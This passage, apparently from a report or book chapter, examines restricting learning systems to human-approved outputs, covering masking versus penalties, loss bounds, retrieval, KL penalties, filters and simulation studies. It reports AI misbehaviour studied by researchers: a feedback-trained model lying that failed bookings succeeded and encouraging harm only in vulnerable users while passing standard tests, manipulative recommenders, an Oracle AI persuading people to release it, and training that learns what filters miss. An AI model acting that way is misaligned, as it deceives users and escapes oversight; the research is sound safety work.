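Penalising invalid choices can work much worse than masking them. In Huang and Ontañón's test game, a program earned points by harvesting resources and could select any square on the map as the unit to command, although usually only two squares held a usable unit. A random pick was valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and about 0.3% on the largest. Masked learners averaged 40 points on all four maps. Penalised learners matched this only on the smallest map, with a penalty of 0.01, and averaged 1 point or less on the three larger maps at every penalty tried. On the smallest map, a penalty of 1 stopped nearly all invalid selections, but the program also stopped earning points.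 A message service is a less extreme case because most of its outputs may be acceptable in most states. A well-chosen penalty could then work about as well as masking for learning, but it would still not eliminate bad messages.

Penalties can also suppress outputs that reviewers would approve. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that use the same internal features for many states. Training that lowers an action's score where it is invalid also lowers it in similar states that the program hasn't reached yet. Under the paper's assumptions, the action's probability in those states shrinks exponentially with training. In the paper's example, a program learns in a corridor not to descend stairs, and has almost unlearned the action by the time it reaches a staircase. In the clinic, complaints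 about "take your tablet" from people who had taken every dose could make the service slow to send it to people who had missed one.

This protection comes entirely from the mask, not from what the system has learned. In the table above, the refused output keeps its score of 2 because training never changes it. If a software update dropped the mask, the service would send that output 67% of the time. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average score fell from 40 to 34 on the smallest map and to 17 on the largest, where the program made about 150 invalid selections in games of at most 200 steps. Zabounidis and colleagues trained a network to predict which actions are valid and used its predictions in place of the mask, which lowered the score by only 2% (from 43.9 to 43.2). That is useful in a game, but for users it would replace a guarantee with a prediction that is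 usually right.

### How much reward the restriction can cost

Limiting a system to approved outputs cannot raise the highest total reward it could earn. It does not lower that maximum if the approved list for each state includes a best output.

Abel and colleagues describe a way to remove actions that meets this condition. Suppose an adviser can estimate the value of every output in every state with an error of at most β, and the program drops every output whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state. The program always keeps the best output, because that output's estimate is at most β too low and the highest estimate is at most β too high, so the gap between them can't exceed 2β. With β = 0.05, the best output might be worth 5.00 but get an estimate of 4.95, while another gets 5.05. The program still keeps the best output, because the difference of 0.10 is equal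 to 2β.

By the same reasoning, every surviving output is within 4β of the best, or 0.20 in this example. Abel and colleagues state this as a limit on the total value the learner can lose, but they prove it only for a single choice. A learner that kept picking the worst surviving output could lose 0.20 each time, for a total of up to 0.20/(1 − 0.9) = 2 when γ is 0.9. The learner stops losing value once it has found the best output.

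Reviewers, however, remove outputs that look harmful, whatever their estimated reward, so they may well remove the best-scoring one. The useful question is then how much the system loses if each list keeps an output that is only nearly as good.

Let V(s) be the highest total discounted reward obtainable from state s without any lists, and let Q(s, a) now stand for the true total from showing a in state s and continuing in the best unrestricted way. Suppose every list contains an output b whose Q(s, b) is at most d below V(s). Consider the simple policy that always shows b, and call its total W(s). Its loss splits into two parts:

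V(s) − W(s) = [V(s) − Q(s, b)] + [Q(s, b) − W(s)]

The part in the first bracket is at most d by assumption. In the other bracket, both totals begin by showing b, so the next reward and the chances of each next state are the same. They differ only in what happens from the next state on, which is again a loss of the form V(s′) − W(s′), multiplied by γ. If M is the largest loss from any state, then M is at most d + γM, and therefore:

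M ≤ d/(1 − γ)

The best policy that stays within the lists loses no more than the simple one. *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) derives the same limit on the loss by summing the series d + γd + γ²d + ⋯.

With d = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. A patient who takes every dose gives the diabetes service a reward of 1 a day, for a discounted total of 10, so this loss is at most 5% of the maximum. The limit can't be lowered without further assumptions, because the loss would reach it if the best message earned 1 every day and the best approved message earned 0.95, giving totals of 10 and 9.5. For a bandit, γ is zero, so the loss is at most d.

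The quantity d includes both the difference in tomorrow's reward and the later consequences of showing b once. If an approved message got just as many people to take their tablets tomorrow but annoyed some of them into leaving the service, d would be large even though tomorrow's rewards were equal.

The limit can also overstate the loss, because it assumes the full loss of d every day. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) gives an exact version for a fixed number of steps, in which the total loss is the sum of the one-step losses in the states that the policy visits. With discounting, each term is multiplied by the matching power of γ. If a list causes a loss of 0.05 only after a missed dose, and the chance that the user has missed one is one in five on any given day, the total loss is 0.1 instead of 0.5.

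A clinic could reverse the reasoning to find a list that is too strict. According to *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a policy with a given total loss must, in at least one state, choose an action that is worse than the best by at least (1 − γ) times that loss. If γ is 0.9 and the lists cause a total loss of 0.5, then in at least one state the best approved message is at least 0.05 worse than the best message overall.

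In medicine, d may be small. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that many treatments are nearly equivalent in the reward that a program measures, such as survival. Messages that remind people to take a tablet probably differ even less. But the health site loses a third of its clicks when reviewers reject the false headline about curing diabetes, and the list exists to prevent those clicks. The formula counts reward, so when the reward is a poor measure of what users need, a large d can be a sign that the reviewers are doing their job.

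### Faster learning and missing data

A shorter list also leaves less to learn. Lauffenburger and colleagues' diabetes trial sent 5,143 texts from a stock of 128. If the program had learned about each text separately, it would have had about 40 trials of each, compared with about 514 if reviewers had cut the stock to ten. When a user reports dizziness, only one message is approved, so the service has nothing to learn.

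In a system that plans ahead, the saving can multiply, because each refused action also rules out everything that would have followed it. Kalweit and colleagues extended their two-route example with up to ten tempting but unsafe branches. Compared with a learner that had to discover the unsafe states through penalties, their method needed 25% fewer samples with one branch and up to 90% fewer with ten. When Abel and colleagues stopped a simulated taxi from dropping its passenger anywhere but the destination, one of the two learning programs they tried solved the task after a few attempts. Even a mild restriction can help. In one control task in *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024), the permitted set covered 70% of all actions on average, and learners restricted to it still reached high rewards significantly faster.

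A restricted learner can get less reward than an unrestricted one if the list excludes effective actions. In another of that paper's tasks, an unrestricted learner got slightly more reward than one of the masked learners, and it almost always used actions outside the permitted set.

The system learns faster with an approved list, but it gathers no data on what reviewers have excluded. Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, point out that when a safety mechanism rejects forbidden actions, the learner can't learn from its mistakes. With approved lists, this makes the loss limit hard to use in practice. Nobody can calculate d without knowing how well the refused outputs would have done, and the service's own records contain nothing about them. A clinic can prove that its loss is at most d/(1 − γ) and have no idea whether d is 0.01 or 0.5. Estimates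 of d have to come from elsewhere, such as records from before the lists existed, a separate trial, or one of the methods for extending a list.

More choice also has a downside that the loss limit doesn't account for. Milani Fard and Pineau calculate the worst total that could result from always picking the least valuable action in each set. Adding an action to a set may lower this worst case and raise the best case, but it can never do the reverse. A learner that has just started may perform anywhere between the two.

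### What approval of single outputs leaves open

The guarantee would hold even if reviewers never made mistakes and the service still harmed people. There are three ways for this to happen.

#### The state may lack the decisive fact

Suppose 2% of users in the "missed a dose" state feel dizzy and haven't said so, and the service sends "go for a walk" a third of the time. Out of 10,000 messages to users in this state, about 67 would tell a dizzy person to go for a walk, even though every message was on the approved list. To prevent this, reviewers would have to approve only messages that suit everyone who might be in that state. That again leaves only "call your clinic", so the system would have nothing to learn.

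The proofs by Abel and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the learner sees the full state. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, instead model a system that sees only a reduced version of the situation, and note that its top-rated action is then likely to be wrong. In their experiment, 1,600 people played a game about fighting wildfires. Players who chose from options narrowed down by an AI did about 30% better than players without help and more than 2% better than the AI alone.

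That arrangement leaves the final choice to a person who has information the program lacks, whereas an approved list leaves it to the program. The reviewers know more about diabetes, but they made their decisions months earlier and have never met the user. The result is therefore not evidence that narrowing a program's choices works equally well, but it does suggest one improvement, which is to let users pick from the approved messages themselves where practical.

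#### A selection of accurate outputs can mislead

Suppose reviewers approve all of a health site's articles about a medicine. The articles are accurate, but some describe the heart attacks it prevents and others the muscle pain it can cause. If readers click more on the articles about muscle pain, a system that explores one time in ten will show those articles 95% of the time. A reader may then stop taking the medicine without having read anything false.

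The mask sets some probabilities to zero and doesn't restrict the others. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe news aggregators that deliver stories supporting what the user already thinks as very weak examples of manipulative AI. Fixing this requires a rule about proportions, such as showing each kind of article at least 40% of the time. The site could instead combine one article of each kind into a single output and have reviewers approve the pair.

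#### Harmless outputs can add up

A reviewer who approves "call your clinic" for someone who missed a dose is picturing one message. A user who gets the same message four days in a row may start to ignore it, including on the day it matters. Reviewers can judge this only if the state includes what the user has already received. With four possible messages, adding the last three received to the state turns each of the three rows into 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rows, so the original 12 pairs become 768. With 128 possible messages, the same change would create about 268 million pairs for each original state.

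Recording a count in the state leaves far fewer pairs to review than recording the full history. If the state records only how many of the last three messages were "call your clinic", a number from 0 to 3, there are 48 pairs to review, and the mask can exactly enforce a limit on how often that message repeats. But reviewers have to know in advance which repetition to count, and a count misses harm that depends on the order of messages or on a combination nobody thought of.

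Kalweit and colleagues let designers set limits on future behavior, such as fewer than two lane changes in ten seconds. Their program learns to forecast how often it will break a limit over the next few steps, and excludes actions whose forecast is too high. Unlike a count of past messages, this method accounts for future steps, but the limit is no longer certain to hold because the forecast is an estimate.

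Milani Fard and Pineau show why approving state-action pairs separately can't enforce a limit on the total loss. Suppose a clinic will accept a total loss of 0.05, and in each of two consecutive states an alternative message would add a loss of 0.03. Approving either alternative alone stays within the limit, but approving both allows a total loss of 0.06. The same problem applies to harm. If a clinic could put numbers on the harm from each message, it could use their method to calculate the most harm its lists allow, by assuming that the learner chooses messages to maximize harm.

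Some sequences of outputs make a bad outcome unavoidable before any output on the list looks bad. Abel and colleagues give the example of a car moving too fast to stop in time, where an overseer has to step in well before the crash. Similarly, an overseer of messages has to refuse outputs that are acceptable now but lead to a state in which every remaining choice is poor.

### A manipulative system with a short list of answers

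Armstrong and O'Rourke take the idea of an approved list to its extreme by confining a question-answering AI, which they call a "low-bandwidth Oracle", to a list of answers, L. They assume that at least one possible answer would eventually persuade people to release the AI, and that release earns it the highest possible reward. Without the list, the AI would give that answer, but it can't if the answer isn't in L. As with the mask, the argument doesn't depend on how clever the system is or what it would do without the restriction.

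In the most restricted version, the AI may answer only yes or no. For longer answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. Reviewers would then not have to read every answer, but the limit is designed for a system that needs a longer message to be persuasive. Length is a poor guide to ordinary harm, because a message as short as "Take two" could seriously harm the wrong patient.

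The argument is strongest for a single answer. Suppose any message of up to 5 bits is safe, which allows 32 answers, but the question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. A user could ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, each Oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

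Ordinary services use their lists far more often than this. Choosing one of 128 texts conveys 7 bits. Patients in Lauffenburger and colleagues' study received about 177 texts each, which could together carry roughly 1,240 bits, or 155 characters of free text. This figure exaggerates the danger because patients have no code for turning reminders into secret sentences, but it shows how quickly repetition weakens a limit on length.

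Armstrong and O'Rourke's answer is the reward that depends only on the next output and that people must settle before asking anything else. In the online discussion of *Oracle paper*, a post announcing the work, a reader asked whether this assumes that the AI will behave well. The post's author replied that people give the system its reward, so they can define it this way and train the system accordingly. That is a fair answer about the reward, but it leaves open whether a very capable system trained this way would ignore the future, as the proof assumes.

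The diabetes service can meet both conditions. With γ = 0, the reward for Monday's message depends only on Tuesday's doses, which the service knows before it sends the next text, so it has no incentive to plan across several days. Removing that incentive solves most of the problem with an AI that is trying to escape, but much less of the problem with a message service, where a harmful sequence can occur without anyone intending it. For example, a bandit that does no planning can still show a reader one alarming article after another.

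Medication reminder services can't meet another condition at all. Armstrong and O'Rourke want answers that describe the world without changing it much, and they advise against questions where the AI can make an unlikely answer come true by giving it. In one of their examples, a company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 because the AI publicly predicted a profit of 6. A reminder is meant to change what the patient does the next day. The system's reward goes up whether the patient took the tablet because the text was helpful or because it was frightening, so only the reviewers' judgement of each text distinguishes the two.

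## Approving the outputs of systems that write text

Reviewers can read every text in a stock of 128, but not everything a language model might write. The model builds a reply from word pieces, each chosen from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 pieces. Most are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁷⁰ made sense, 10²⁴ would remain, which is far too many to read. The number of possible states is also vast, because each state includes the user's own words.

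Reviewers therefore need something smaller to approve. They can approve fixed answers that the model matches to what users write, messages it drafts in advance, templates it rephrases, each reply just before it is sent, or only the sources it draws on. These five designs can be compared using a hypothetical text from a user of the diabetes service: "Missed my tablet this morning and the room keeps spinning. Should I take it now?" The reviewers approved only "call your clinic" for someone who reports dizziness, so the user should get that reply.

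### Matching the user's words to an approved answer

In the strictest design, the language model scores how well the text it reads fits each state but doesn't write any text itself. The program picks the state with the highest score, and the policy chooses from that state's approved list. If no score reaches a set threshold, the program sends a fixed reply that people approved for this purpose. A service that answers questions can skip the states and match each question directly to an approved answer.

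A person has then read every text the user can receive. But reviewers approved pairs of state and output, and the model now supplies the state. The user's text mentions the missed dose plainly and the dizziness only indirectly. If "missed a dose" scores 0.8 and "reports dizziness" scores 0.6, the mask applies the wrong list, which includes "take your tablet" and "go for a walk". The threshold doesn't help, because 0.8 is a strong match. It would be safer to treat the user as dizzy whenever the dizziness score exceeds, say, 0.1, regardless of the other scores, but the service would then send more healthy people to the clinic.

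It also matters whether the program or the model controls when the system declines to answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fail on unanswerable questions. With a threshold in the program, the system can decline even when the model would have answered, though this still depends on the scores.

Karine and Marlin (2025), in *Combining LLM decision and RL action selection to improve RL policy*, give the language model an even smaller role. A bandit picks a message, and the model reads any preference the user has expressed and decides only whether to send that message or nothing. They tested this on simulated users. In the diabetes service, the model could stop "go for a walk" after reading about the spinning room, but the alternative would have to be "call your clinic" rather than nothing, because a dizzy user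 shouldn't be left without a message.

### Drafting messages for people to approve

A language model can also write messages in advance. Staff ask it for 200 drafts, reviewers decide which ones to approve in each state, and a bandit chooses among the approved drafts. After the review, the system has a fixed list of texts, so everything proved about the mask applies to it.

This could fill a gap in the diabetes service, which has no message telling a dizzy user to check his blood sugar and drink something sugary. A model can draft ten versions in seconds. If a reviewer mistakenly approves one that recommends diet cola, which contains no sugar, the bandit may send it to every dizzy user. The design also doesn't read incoming texts, so the service still needs a matching step or a button marked "I feel dizzy" to assign this user to the right state.

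Reviewing drafts takes more work than generating them. If each draft needs a separate decision for each of three states, 200 drafts require 600 decisions. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier project in which ChatGPT quickly wrote thirteen lesson messages for parents about children's exercise, but experts still had to review them. In *Generator-Mediated Bandits*, Brooks, Durham and colleagues (2025) note that a designer can query a model many times without sending any of the text to users. They use these queries to estimate what kind of text each prompt produces, but the queries could also supply drafts for review.

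People who work with texts approved in advance seem to value that approval. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), teaching assistants felt confident that pre-approved, reused feedback matched the instructor's intent, though their confidence doesn't show that the feedback was accurate.

### Rephrasing an approved template

Fixed texts can't respond to what a user has just written. For *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who had used a service that encourages exercise. One said they had sometimes written a whole paragraph, and the service had only told them to write down how many minutes they had walked.

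One version of that service was meant to fix this by rephrasing its messages. A bandit picked one of four kinds of message, such as the benefits of walking or the costs of not walking. GPT-4 Turbo then rewrote the template for that kind to suit the user's answers and comments. Its instructions were to stay strictly within the chosen kind and avoid harmful language. Users rated these messages more helpful than the plain templates.

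The probability that a user in state s receives a particular text y is now:

P(y | s) = sum over the templates a in A(s) of π(a | s) × p(y | a, s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks template a, and p(y | a, s) is the probability that the model turns that template into y. The mask controls only π. Because p is above zero for practically any text, the user could in principle receive almost anything. Brooks and colleagues also observe that the bandit selects the query but cannot control the response. Song and colleagues write that rephrasing expands the choice beyond a finite set.

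The messages that Song and colleagues print show this happening on a small scale. Two of the templates mention a 30-minute walk. In versions of the service where the model also chose the kind of message, it suggested 20 minutes to one user and 10 to another. Even when the bandit chose the kind of message and the model had strict instructions, the model turned a template about others in the group meeting their walking goals into a claim that many peers were finding creative ways to stay active. None of the model's listed inputs described what the peers were doing. These changes probably didn't harm the participants, who were mostly university students, but similar changes would be riskier in a template that mentions tablets.

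For the user whose room is spinning, the service might correctly pick "call your clinic", and the model might turn it into "Sorry you're feeling rough! That can happen after a missed dose, so take your tablet, have a rest, and call your clinic if it doesn't pass." This message keeps the approved words but adds an explanation and two instructions that nobody approved, and it advises calling only if the dizziness continues.

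A program could compare the new version with the approved sentence and send the approved sentence whenever the new version changes a number or adds an instruction. This protects only against changes the program can detect. Keeping the approved sentence word for word and letting the model choose a greeting from a list would be safer, but little of the reply would then respond to what the user wrote.

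Rephrasing also complicates learning. If an alarming version of a reminder gets someone to take a tablet, an ordinary bandit credits the template rather than the alarming wording. Brooks and colleagues instead use one model to predict the features of the text that each query will produce, and another to predict the reward from those features. In simulations, their method learned faster than standard bandits. The method improves the choice of query but doesn't limit what the language model writes.

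### Drafting a reply for someone to approve

A person can instead read each reply before it goes out. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes how a large Dutch hospital did this from March to June 2024. Software sorted patients' messages into four categories: general, results, medications and paperwork. A language model received each message, parts of the patient's record and instructions for that category. The model drafted a reply, and a clinician reviewed it.

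*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that interviews a patient, summarises the case and drafts a message with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician, who can see the whole conversation, edits the draft and authorises it, or chooses a fixed message and follows up with the patient directly. The physician approves only this final message. During the interview, a second model checks each reply to the patient and removes individual medical advice.

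This design deals best with a mistaken state, because the reviewer sees what the user wrote. A nurse who reads "the room keeps spinning" can discard a draft about missed tablets. But if the message also asks about a tablet and the software has filed it under "medications", the draft may answer that question correctly and leave out the dizziness. A nurse who checks only the draft's accuracy could approve it. The reply also has to wait for the nurse's approval, so the service should send "call your clinic" straight away and hold only the longer answer.

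People edit some systems' drafts much more than others'. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), 17 tutors supervised a Google model that taught mathematics by chat, and sent 74.4% of its 3,617 drafts unchanged. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and had to edit nearly all of the ones they used. The tasks differ, since the mathematics model had the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, while a reply to a patient may depend on facts missing from the record. Many of the studies of replies to patients also used older models.

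After the tutoring trial, the tutors reviewed the 926 drafts they had changed and found no harmful content and only five factual errors. This count would not include errors they had overlooked during the trial. The most common reason for a change, in 44.3% of cases, was that the model's questions were making the student impatient, which a fact-checking program would not have detected.

### Approving the sources instead of the answer

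Reading every reply takes time, so people often approve only the documents from which the model may answer. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) describes the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation. The program converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the approved passages with the most similar numbers. It adds these passages to the model's instructions, and the model writes an answer.

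Limiting a chatbot to documents that people have reviewed often helps a lot. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, asked chatbots 62 questions about cancer. Without documents, the chatbots gave false or unfounded answers about 40% of the time. When limited to reviewed pages from Japan's National Cancer Center, GPT-4 gave no such answers and the older GPT-3.5 gave two. Both declined to answer all 31 questions that the pages didn't cover, but GPT-4 also declined 9 of the 31 that the pages did cover.

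Other studies found that reference texts greatly reduced invented content but did not eliminate it. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, access to a surgical guideline cut invented content from 42% to 4%. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* reports that reference texts cut the share of prescriptions with invented advice from 19.7% to 4.7%. Eight of the ten remaining errors concerned interactions between drugs, mostly in prescriptions where the model had to combine several package inserts.

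A model can give a wrong answer from a correct page without inventing anything. For example, a model using the approved NHS page on gliclazide could tell the dizzy user to take the missed dose when he remembers, but leave out the exception for when the next dose is almost due. The answer also wouldn't mention dizziness, which may be covered on a page that the program didn't retrieve. Reviewers approve a page's statements together with their conditions, but the model selects which ones to repeat and to whom.

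The program may also retrieve the wrong passages. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts judged only 21.8% of the top 16 passages relevant, and for 31% of questions they judged none relevant.

Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in clinical practice*, show how a conversation can make this worse. Their system could use only one document, a European heart guideline. They asked it the same question about medication after bypass surgery 100 times, and another model judged 5% of the answers unsupported. When the question came after ten other questions and answers, the figure was 40%. The earlier conversation had led the search to return passages about a different procedure. One answer gave a treatment an official-looking grade, "Class IIb, Level B", that was not in the supplied text. The test used a single question, so 40% is not a general error rate,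 but it shows that a system can give many unsupported answers even when its only source is an approved one.

Even harmless documents can make a model give unsafe answers more often. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) tested a small model, Llama-3-8B, on dangerous questions, such as how to write malware. The model gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without documents and 7.9% of the time with safe ones. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found that safe documents on the same topic raised the rate in some models but not others.

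*Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* recommends that clinicians independently review the evidence for higher-risk messages, even when the model drafted them from approved sources. In these cases, the sources improve the draft, and the clinician approves the answer.

### Ratings and the penalty for drift

To train a text-writing system on human ratings, developers train a second model to predict which of two replies people would prefer, and use its prediction as the reward. The system then becomes less likely to write replies like the ones people disliked. But people rate only a sample of the replies, and training on their ratings never reduces the probability of a reply to zero.

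Because the predicted reward can be wrong, developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, typically the model as it was before this training. The system then maximises:

average reward − β × Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The sum runs over all possible replies y. For each one, π(y) is its probability under the model in training and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and β sets the price of drift. If r(y) is the reward for reply y, the best policy under this formula is:

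π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since e raised to any power is positive, every reply that the reference model could give keeps some probability. The penalty discourages changes in probability but does not rule out any of these replies.

For a dizzy user, the reference model might output "call your clinic" 99% of the time and "go for a walk" 1% of the time. If raters who don't know the user is dizzy find the walking message friendlier, its reward might be 0.5 higher.

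| Limit | Probability of "go for a walk" |
|---|---|
| Reference model, no further training | 1% |
| Penalty with β = 1 | 1.6% |
| Penalty with β = 0.1 | 60% |
| Mask | 0% |

A larger β brings the probability back towards 1% but never below it, because the penalty pulls the model towards the reference, including the reference's mistakes. The penalty also averages over all replies, so a large relative change in the probability of a rare reply adds little to the penalty. If training raises the probability of a harmful reply from one in a million to one in a thousand, the divergence grows by only about 0.006.

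A mask can also restrict a language model to a list of approved texts. At each step, the program gives zero probability to every word piece that could not continue one of those texts. Banning individual words is much weaker, because harmless words such as "take", "two" and "tablets" can combine into a harmful instruction. Vedadi and colleagues restrict their model's word choice in this way to give its case notes a fixed structure, but that doesn't determine what the model writes about the patient.

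### Automatic filters

A filter reads each finished reply and lets it through or stops it. It can be a blocker trained on reviewers' past decisions, a set of rules, or a language model told what to look for.

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, compared rules with a model's judgement in mental-health conversations. Two trainee clinical psychologists decided on four rules, one of which is that a reply to someone in crisis must include a crisis line. A language model answers fifteen factual questions about each exchange, a simple text search answers a sixteenth, and a program applies the rules to the answers. The researchers proved that the rules are consistent with one another, but they acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that the model's answers are true.

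For comparison, the same language model was given the rules and told to judge the replies directly. On the one check that could be scored against the clinicians' labels, each method missed 2 of 13 violations. The rules raised false alarms in 48% of the acceptable cases and the judge in 28%. The judge also made some strange mistakes, such as marking 55 of 65 replies that already contained a crisis line as needing one. The same model detected the line in 54 of those 55 replies when its only task was to check for one.

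The rule-based filter was also sensitive to small changes. After its rules and questions were revised, it blocked 16% of replies to 500 borderline prompts, up from 6%. The main cause was the new wording of the questions, which left the model unable to determine some facts. The filter then treated those facts as dangerous. Only 56 of the 500 replies passed unchanged. However, the researchers could trace the problem to particular questions, which they could not do with the judge.

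Another rule forbids replies that name a medication and tell someone to take it. Read literally, it would block "take your gliclazide now" but let "take your tablet now" reach the dizzy user.

Two misses in 13 cases are too few to give a reliable miss rate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 42%. If a model wrote a million replies and 1,000 were harmful, a filter with a miss rate in that range would let through between 40 and 420 of the harmful ones. More could get through if the model keeps learning from users, because harmful replies that the filter misses can earn a high reward, while those it stops earn none. Training would then favour harmful replies that the filter can't recognise, and a miss rate measured before training would be too low.

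## Experiments in simulation

A learner that may harm people can't ethically practise on them, so researchers have mostly studied unrestricted learning with simulated users. They have also used simulations to test blockers, methods for adding to a list of approved outputs, and methods for dropping restrictions that are too strict.

### What unrestricted learners did

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They set up 28 kinds of conversation in four groups. In one group, a user tells a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs. In another, a user asks for a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see. The other two groups covered political questions and advice on whether to try something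 harmful for the first time. A language model wrote 128,000 opening situations, and other models played the users and rated the replies.

The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was a small one that had already been through safety training, so at first it behaved well almost everywhere. In each round, it talked to simulated users, and the researchers then trained it to give replies more like the highest-rated ones. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted encouragement. It also told users that failed bookings had gone through, because users who heard about an error tended to give a thumbs down.

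In a further test, most therapy users rated sound advice highly, and only 2% rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The background notes on the 2% implied that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and gave everyone else normal advice. It still did so when the notes didn't mention gullibility. This is easy to miss, because someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also showed no difference between this model and the original.

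Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little, even at 75% of the data. The model did score better on safety tests, however. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which helped in some settings. In the booking conversations it stopped the lies, but the chatbot began talking users out of their trips instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

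That filter only cleaned the training data and didn't stop replies from reaching users, so it was weaker than a blocker. The result still supports the worry that training favours whatever a filter misses, since the model learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had passed. An approved list would work better for bookings. The program can detect whether the tool returned an error, so reviewers could approve "your ticket is booked" only for the state in which it is true.

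Harmful behaviour was no more common when Williams and colleagues trained for rewards up to ten steps ahead than when they trained for rewards one or two steps ahead. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. They found similar harm in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are also small by current standards.

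Planning did matter in the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans. Their program made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source. A strongly left-wing user started out clicking 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing an article from the other side makes such a user click more on articles from their own side, up to 75% of the time. The program used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify which side a user was on. It then showed mostly articles from the opposite side, and in the second half it got the extra clicks by showing articles from the user's own side. A centrist user, whose opinions the articles couldn't change, got centrist articles.

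The manipulation earned the program little more reward than a simple strategy that chose at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck to the source with the best record. Yet every training run produced the manipulative strategy. A list of approved sources would not have helped, because reviewers would probably have approved all three, but a limit on how often each source appears would have.

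*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) measures how far a recommender can shift its users' preferences. The recommender could choose from only six kinds of selection. The paper scores engagement both by the preferences users had at the time and by those they had at the start.

| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | Engagement by original preferences |
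|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next step | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users ended up choosing items that would not have appealed to them at the start. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by 30%.

To apply such a penalty to real people, a company would need a model of how their preferences change. The researchers trained one on recorded choices and used it as a simulator. Its estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but were much too high for the worst one. On a combined score that also counts the preferences users would have developed with random recommendations, the unpenalised recommender trained in this simulator scored 3.36, while the model's estimate was 7.17. The penalised recommender scored 15.52, and the estimate was 15.15.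 A company that relied on the model would therefore have underestimated the benefit of the penalty.

*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates overuse of social media. The simulated users act partly from habit and partly by planning, and can drift from a brief visit into a long session with unpleasant after-effects. The researchers ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. When the recommender was built only to raise engagement, users who found most of the content addictive mostly ended up overusing it, while those who found little of it addictive gradually left.

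Adding a second module that earned reward when users stayed away reduced overuse, but many users then quit altogether. When both modules learned from every interaction, more users settled into moderate use. The paper calls the reduction in overuse substantial but gives no percentages. The remedy changes only the reward, so it would not address false or dangerous items.

### A blocker trained on human decisions

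In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) ran an early test of a blocker on three Atari games. For each game, they chose an event to count as a catastrophe, meaning something the learner must never do, even at the start of training. The catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

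For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the learner was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher blocked the action, substituted a safe one and gave the learner a penalty. The researchers used these decisions to train the blocker, a neural network that took the screen and the proposed action as input. They set it to block too much rather than too little. It then replaced the human for 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

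Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths per frame fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001, but that still amounts to about 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames.

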